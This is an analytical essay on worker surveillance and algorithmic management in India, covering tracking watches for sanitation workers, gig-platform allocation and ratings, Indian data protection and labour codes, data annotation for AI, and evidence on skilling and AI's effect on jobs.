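By early 2022 the watches were affecting pay. In Undark's *In India, Digital Snooping on Sanitation Workers*, a supervisor says that workers lose their pay if the watch switches off or places them outside their area, even when the paper register marks them present. Pradeep, a sewage-truck driver, spent days proving that he had been at work during a week when the system showed him as inactive. Sweepers who finished early kept walking only to keep their dot moving on the control-room screen.

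Many of the women avoided using the toilet on duty because they feared the watch's camera. The project's former coordinator told Undark that nobody could turn on the camera or microphone remotely, but the workers had no way to check. Their union's former president called the watch a handcuff. Most of the workers are Dalits or from other lower castes.

Imtac India, the company that runs the scheme, says the watches have increased productivity. As an example, it says some cities saved public money by catching employees who had passed their work to other people. That may be a good reason to check attendance, but it doesn't make the streets any cleaner if the stand-ins were already sweeping them.

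### Employers' reasons and the wider evidence

Other employers have reasons for monitoring workers that Guha's account leaves out. Sahu and Dutta, in *Employee Monitoring*, mention distractions at home, weak computer security and staff who secretly hold a second job. Founding Fuel's *What employers don’t know about employee monitoring* quotes the managing director of a large Indian media group, who hoped that cameras and real-time measurement would mean "No employee can cheat on you". Raju and Rawat point out in *From Bathroom Restrictions to “Algorithmic Cruelty”* that employers also try to make surveillance sound less threatening. Merchador, for example, presented its scores as a fairer and more transparent form of appraisal.

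In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples with more than 23,000 people, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but they did find that it increases stress. This average can hide large differences between workplaces, such as a warehouse where output is easy to count and an office where it is counted badly.

One of the best counterexamples to Guha is a randomised trial that the economists Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan ran in village schools in Rajasthan and published in 2012. Cameras with tamper-proof dates recorded whether teachers came to work, and pay depended on the number of days they attended. Absence fell by 21 percentage points, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Nobody tracked the teachers' movements during the day, and pupils and parents also cared about attendance. The economists attributed much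 of the effect to the pay.

There is some evidence that monitoring can also improve safety. In a 2011 study of two American haulage firms, Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski found that cameras in the cab, combined with coaching, reduced risky driving by more than a third at one firm and about half at the other.

Evidence on job quality in India is still limited. Deshmukh (2026), in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, summarises an IIT Madras white paper that lists workplace monitoring, work intensity and stress among the subjects that need more research.

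### Indian law since 2021

In 2021 Guha said that India had an "absolute policy vacuum". It had no law against facial recognition and none on how far employers could monitor their staff. He thought the data protection bill then under discussion was weaker than the expert committee's version, and that recent changes had diluted the labour laws. India has since passed a data protection law and brought new labour codes into force, so the vacuum is no longer absolute, but workers have gained less than these changes might suggest.

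The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires organisations to keep personal data secure, report breaches, and keep data accurate if they are likely to use it for decisions about a person. Organisations normally need a person's consent to use their data, but the Act lets employers use it without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect themselves from loss or liability. People have the right to see and correct their data only if they consented to its use or volunteered it. An employer that relies on the employment exception would therefore have to keep its scores accurate, but a worker in Radhika's position would have no right under the Act to inspect or correct them. Under the Rules of November 2025, most of these duties begin only in May 2027.

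Public employees have another protection in the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised as fundamental in 2017. A government body that intrudes on it needs a legal basis, a legitimate need and proportionate means. Anushka Jain, a lawyer at the Internet Freedom Foundation, applied these tests to Chandigarh's watches in an interview with Sarkar for *Chandigarh Govt Is Using Watches to Track Sanitation Workers*. She argued that a city order was not a sufficient legal basis and that the city could check attendance in much less intrusive ways. Imtac India maintains that the watches are legal. Jain's argument is harder to use against a private employer, because fundamental rights mainly bind the state.

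The four labour codes, in force since November 2025, replaced 29 older laws on wages, industrial relations, social security and safety. Guha's complaint about dilution still has some basis, since factories with fewer than 300 workers can now lay people off without government permission, up from 100 under the old law. However, the Industrial Relations Code requires employers to give notice before they introduce new rules of discipline, and a union could argue that this covers a scoring system with penalties. The codes limit working hours, but a picker on a legal eight-hour shift can still have to collect an item every 30 seconds.

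## Gig work, data annotation and skilling

Unlike the warehouse pickers near Bangalore, who were employed for a month at a time, most people who work through a delivery or ride-hailing app have no employer. The software that monitors them also assigns their jobs and sets their pay. Guha has written a little about this work and about the people who prepare data for AI, and less about training.

### What Guha has said

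The main source is the 2021 workshop paper *A Material Lens to Investigate the Gendered Impact of the AI Industry*, which Guha co-wrote as third author with Mohla and Bagh. The three posted a revised version, *Thinking beyond Bias*, in June 2024.

Guha's brief descriptions of the *Coffee House Experience* episode, "AI, Labor and Public Policy", and of the Indian School of Business panel do not mention gig work, annotation or skilling. Neither recording is dated. He does not appear to have published anything on India's gig-work law, annotators' pay or the government's training schemes, so the discussion of those subjects below applies his framework to other people's evidence.

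In the paper, Mohla and colleagues argue that AI companies and digital platforms depend on each other. AI companies need more labelled data than they can afford to produce in-house, so they buy it in small pieces from people scattered across platforms. The platforms in turn use machine learning to run their business. Someone who does one fragment of a task is easy to replace and rarely meets a colleague, which weakens workers' bargaining power and pushes down wages. Mohla and colleagues call this a distributed form of digital Taylorism.

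The paper's evidence for India is thin. It relies on a 2017 International Labour Organization survey of online crowd workers. Only one in three respondents was a woman, and 15% of women mentioned domestic care as a factor in their choice of work, compared with 5% of men. The three conclude that crowd work is especially unattractive to women, but the figures on care could equally mean that some women choose crowd work because they can do it at home.

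### How an app manages a worker

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, rate or discipline work. On a delivery app it starts soon after the worker signs up. A researcher who joined one wrote in The India Forum (2025) that the platform charged 400 rupees to register and another 2,000 for branded clothing and a bag, which it could deduct from future earnings.

Many apps make workers compete for shifts. Swiggy, a food delivery company, sorts riders into bronze, silver and gold tiers using customer ratings, cancellations and compliance with its rules. A rider in Belagavi told IT for Change that gold-tier riders could book shifts well in advance, while everyone else had to wait until the day before, when peak-hour slots filled up within 15 minutes.

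During the shift, software matches orders to riders using their location, their record and forecasts of demand. Pay can depend on vehicle type, demand and the rider's performance, and the platform can change its rates without notice. Each late delivery or bad rating goes into the rider's record and affects the next allocation, so one unhappy customer can cost a rider money several times.

Bonuses give the platform a reason to withhold orders from riders who are close to earning them. In an invented example, a rider earns 40 rupees an order and a bonus of 200 rupees for completing 20 orders in a day. The twentieth order costs the platform 240 rupees if this rider takes it, but only 40 if it goes to someone far from the bonus.

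Zomato riders in Bengaluru told IT for Change that orders dried up as they approached the bonus target and went to riders several kilometres away. The slowdown may also be unintentional. A bonus draws more riders onto the road, so each gets fewer orders, and a rider who needs only one more order notices the wait more. Zomato's allocation records could show whether the slowdown is deliberate, but researchers do not have them.

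### Two studies of Indian platform workers

IT for Change and the Centre for Labour Studies at the National Law School in Bengaluru interviewed 26 workers and five union organisers between November 2024 and February 2025. They recruited interviewees partly through unions. Half the workers came from a single Amazon warehouse in Manesar, near Delhi, and only one was a ride-hailing driver. The study is good evidence of how people can be treated under these systems, but not of how often this happens.

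Its most convincing findings concern rules that workers can see. Urban Company, which sends cleaners and beauticians to people's homes, has an "auto-acceptance" setting that assigns jobs without letting the worker refuse. People who turn it on may earn more, but they have trouble taking breaks and cannot easily turn it off the same day. Workers said the company excused cancellations only after an accident, or for illness with a doctor's note. A union organiser said that women with families find it hard to use the setting and earn less as a result. This account supports Guha's paper better than the 2017 survey does.

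Good ratings did not help workers much. One Urban Company worker whose rating had never fallen below 4.8 out of 5 had seen no increase in earnings. A bad rating, however, could lead the company to shut down a worker's account.

Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, give a more favourable account. They interviewed 16 gig workers around Delhi and Bengaluru, and 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Guha is a fellow of CeRAI, the IIT Madras centre that published the study. One author used to work for an Indian gig platform.

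They met an electrician who had handed out visiting cards without finding any work, then joined a platform and paid off his debts. They also heard of an app that logs drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. But one worker had been penalised for not wearing the company T-shirt even though he had sent a selfie showing him in it. An interviewee also described a rider who lost 3,200 rupees over a single customer complaint.

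The research group Paigam ran a much larger survey, of about 10,000 drivers and riders in eight cities. IT for Change reports that more than 68% of them complained of unexplained deductions. Kumar and Narayanan give the same figure for cab drivers alone.

Most of the 16 workers in the study believed that people, such as a supervisor or "a team in Bangalore", decided who got which order. The paper treats this as a misunderstanding, since software allocates the orders. I think the workers are partly right, because managers choose the targets, the penalties and what the software optimises for. Guha criticises AI ethics for hiding choices like these by blaming the technology.

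Guha's paper is probably too pessimistic about workers' bargaining power. Kumar and Narayanan saw grocery riders in Delhi strike over a pay cut by logging out of the app. Some riders whose own pay had not changed joined them, and the company raised its rates. Platforms can resist, though. Riders in Bengaluru believe that Swiggy breaks up gatherings by sending everyone orders in opposite directions, and IT for Change notes that Swiggy has blocked protesters' accounts.

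Namma Yatri complicates Guha's emphasis on ownership. This ride-hailing app charges drivers a flat subscription and takes no commission, so they keep the whole fare. Yet the one driver IT for Change interviewed said he saw fewer rides after the app flagged him for cancellations. If he was right about the cause, drivers can keep more of the money and still have no say in how the app allocates rides.

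The two studies disagree about the remedy. Kumar and Narayanan want a legal right to an explanation and to human review of serious decisions. They also want a shared digital record that would let workers carry their ratings and work history between platforms. IT for Change doubts that human review is enough, because managers often defer to the software. When an Urban Company worker missed a job because of a network fault, he was told that nobody could help because he had not accepted the job. IT for Change wants workers and unions involved in designing the systems, which is closer to Guha's demand for control.

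### What the Code on Social Security provides

The Code on Social Security came into force with the other labour codes in November 2025, and the government issued its central rules on 8 May 2026. According to India's Press Information Bureau, the Code provides for life and disability cover, accident insurance, health and maternity benefits, and old-age protection.

Platforms pay for part of this. According to Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *India's Gig Economy Workers Under Social Security Code 2020*, they must contribute between 1% and 2% of annual turnover to a social security fund, up to a limit of 5% of what they pay gig and platform workers. For a rider who earns 15,000 rupees a month, the limit is 750 rupees. An ordinary employer normally pays 12% of basic wages into the provident fund, which would be 1,800 rupees if the whole 15,000 counted as basic pay.

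CAalley's *Gig workers must work 90 days a year for social security benefits* (2026) reports that under the final rules, workers also have to work 90 days a year with one platform, or 120 days across several, to qualify. Someone who works 80 days for one app and 30 for another therefore gets nothing, despite working more days than someone who qualifies with 90 days on a single app. This penalises people for switching between platforms, which is one of the few ways they can respond to a pay cut.

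The government told platforms to connect their systems to eShram, the national register of informal workers, by 21 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *India mandates aggregator onboarding to eShram portal to expand social security coverage*. Registration alone does not provide benefits such as hospital cover, which depend on schemes that the central government has to draw up.

The Code does not make platform workers employees, entitle them to a minimum wage, or give them the right to contest a blocked account. Some states go a little further. Karnataka's 2025 law lets workers ask about the automated systems that affect them, but IT for Change points out that the law creates no body to hear challenges to decisions and does not give unions the same right to information.

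### From a room in Mumbai to a chatbot

Gig work and data annotation are starting to merge. Uber has piloted a scheme in India that lets drivers earn extra money by doing digital tasks in its app. Kumar and Narayanan propose a wider system of "data gigs", in which workers would start with photographs and short voice recordings, and could move up to detailed labelling and then to checking AI systems for safety.

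BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes the work of a woman it calls Muskan, a former schoolteacher in her early forties. She lives in Govandi, a crowded suburb of Mumbai with many waste-processing sites. Around midday, while her children are at school, she props her phone on a stack of books and records a script of medical information. She also transcribes interviews.

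Muskan works freelance for a local NGO, which is building a chatbot on women's sexual and reproductive health in partnership with the Gates Foundation. Her recordings and transcripts become the chatbot's training data. Developers generally train speech software on recordings paired with correct transcripts until it can transcribe new voices. Transcribed interviews can also teach a chatbot the words women use to describe symptoms, which it would not learn from a medical textbook.

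This work takes more skill than the phrase "data entry" implies. Muskan has to read medical language clearly and make sense of what other women say. BehanBox argues that the AI industry systematically devalues the knowledge of the women and young people who do such work. Muskan also supplies the phone and a quiet room, which an employer with an office would have to pay for.

Data work does not have to be poorly paid. Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru that collects speech in Indian languages, told TIME in 2023 that it paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. It also passes on money to workers when it resells the data they made. This gives them a continuing claim to income from their data, which the man in Karur with a camera on his forehead does not have, but they still do not own or control the models that companies build.

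In April 2026 a video showed hundreds of workers at a garment factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, sewing with cameras on their heads. Bhattacharya writes that some of them work twelve-hour shifts, six days a week. One worker, Ravi Kumar, said the recordings were meant to train a robot and would lead to job losses.

First-person video is useful because it shows a task from roughly the position of a robot's camera. Developers can use it to train a model to predict the next movement of the hands, then adapt the model to a robot's arms. Sewing is hard to learn this way because cloth stretches and folds, and video does not record how hard the fingers press. The footage may therefore be less useful than the workers fear, at least for now.

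Even so, Guha's argument about ownership applies here more than in almost any other case, because skilled workers could end up competing against a machine that learned their skill from them.

### The case for skilling

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) makes the government's case for training. It bases this case on India's more than 9 million technology and customer service workers and its large pool of young people with digital skills, and recommends an India AI Talent Mission. In the foreword, NITI Aayog's chief executive, BVR Subrahmanyam, says the mission would teach AI throughout the education system, retrain workers on a massive scale and attract talent from abroad.

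The objection is that training may add no jobs. In an invented example, a town has 100 posts and 100 qualified people, all employed. A scheme then trains 200 more, so when employers next fill the posts, 300 equally qualified people apply and 200 go without. About 67 of the trainees can expect to be hired. The scheme can report them as successes, but as many of the original 100 lose their posts. Employers can also offer lower pay, because two others are waiting for every post.

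In a randomised trial published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues found something like this in France when they tested intensive job-search help for educated young people. Those who got help found stable work sooner, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who did not get it, especially where jobs were scarce. The trial did not test training, but the same problem arises whenever people compete for a fixed number of posts.

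Skills do not guarantee bargaining power either, because a platform can control whether workers get to sell them. After one Urban Company worker complained about his work area, the company removed sofa cleaning from his profile and left him with bathroom cleaning, a worse job. He told IT for Change that the company justified the change by citing a customer complaint that did not exist.

Mohla and colleagues, including Guha, stress that retraining takes time and money, which is harder on women who also do most of the housework, and harder still without public healthcare or social security. They also note that little research exists on whether enough new jobs will replace the ones that disappear.

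Supporters of skilling can reply that the number of posts is not fixed. If a company opens an office in the town because it can now hire trained staff, and adds 100 posts, only 100 people are left without a post. Better-trained workers may also produce more, which lets existing firms expand. India's IT industry grew partly because foreign clients could find large numbers of engineers there. If some of the original posts had been vacant for lack of qualified people, training would have filled them straight away.

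This is a good reply where a shortage of skills holds employers back. If they lack customers, capital or electricity instead, training will mostly add to the number of trained people waiting for jobs. In the example, the number of jobs would have to triple for everyone to have one. The Isaac Centre for Public Policy's *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026) calls for both targeted AI training and more productive work outside farming, which seems right to me.

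### Evidence on jobs in 2025 and 2026

Indian policymakers were worried about AI before the latest systems arrived. Kumar and Narayanan, in *AI and the Future of Work in India*, report that the government's 2024–25 Economic Survey described AI's rising capabilities and falling costs as a threat to the existing workforce. They consider low-value service jobs the most vulnerable.

ICRIER's *AI and Jobs* looks at IT, the industry where this threat seems most immediate. ICRIER, an economics institute in New Delhi, surveyed 651 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026 about generative AI, employment and skills, and also conducted in-depth interviews. It explains that Indian IT employs a vast number of developers on standardised, repeatable tasks, where generative AI raises productivity fastest.

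OpenAI, which sells such tools, supported the study. That is a reason to look closely at the questions and the choice of firms, but not to dismiss the results. A bigger limitation is that the survey ended in January 2026, and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then. It also covered IT firms, so it is weak evidence about the delivery riders and garment workers who are much more typical of Indian employment.

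*The future of work in India*, from the Isaac Centre for Public Policy, summarises an event at which S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said that macroeconomic evidence did not yet support claims of large-scale job displacement in India. Another speaker, Ram Singh, saw a warning in the United States, where the economy was growing by more than 2% a year with almost no growth in employment.

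In October 2026 CeRAI published a white paper that breaks jobs into tasks. Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) quotes its distinction between jobs where AI does most of the skilled work and a person mainly checks the result, and jobs where the person stays in charge and uses AI as a tool. The researchers drew on evidence from outsourcing, manufacturing, small businesses, sanitation, finance, law and software, and found that every job in their sample had changed in some way rather than simply disappearing.

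This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a job can change and still exist while employing far fewer people. If a firm replaces ten clerks with one person who checks the software's output, nine people are out of work. ICRIER's approach of asking firms about employment is better suited to detecting such losses, while the white paper covers far more kinds of work.

The white paper's strongest warning is about young people. Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) reports that AI could automate the routine part of entry-level jobs even where the jobs survive. Junior staff have traditionally learned judgement by doing that routine work. According to Deshmukh, the paper's examples include resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing standard code. Firms could have new recruits supervise AI and correct its mistakes instead, or hire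 fewer recruits. The paper leaves open which they will do.

A skilling course can teach someone to use an AI tool but cannot easily replace two years of supervised practice. Automation is also creating some new roles, such as robot operators and specialists who handle cases that AI cannot. Existing surveys do not systematically record whether these are steady jobs or piecework.
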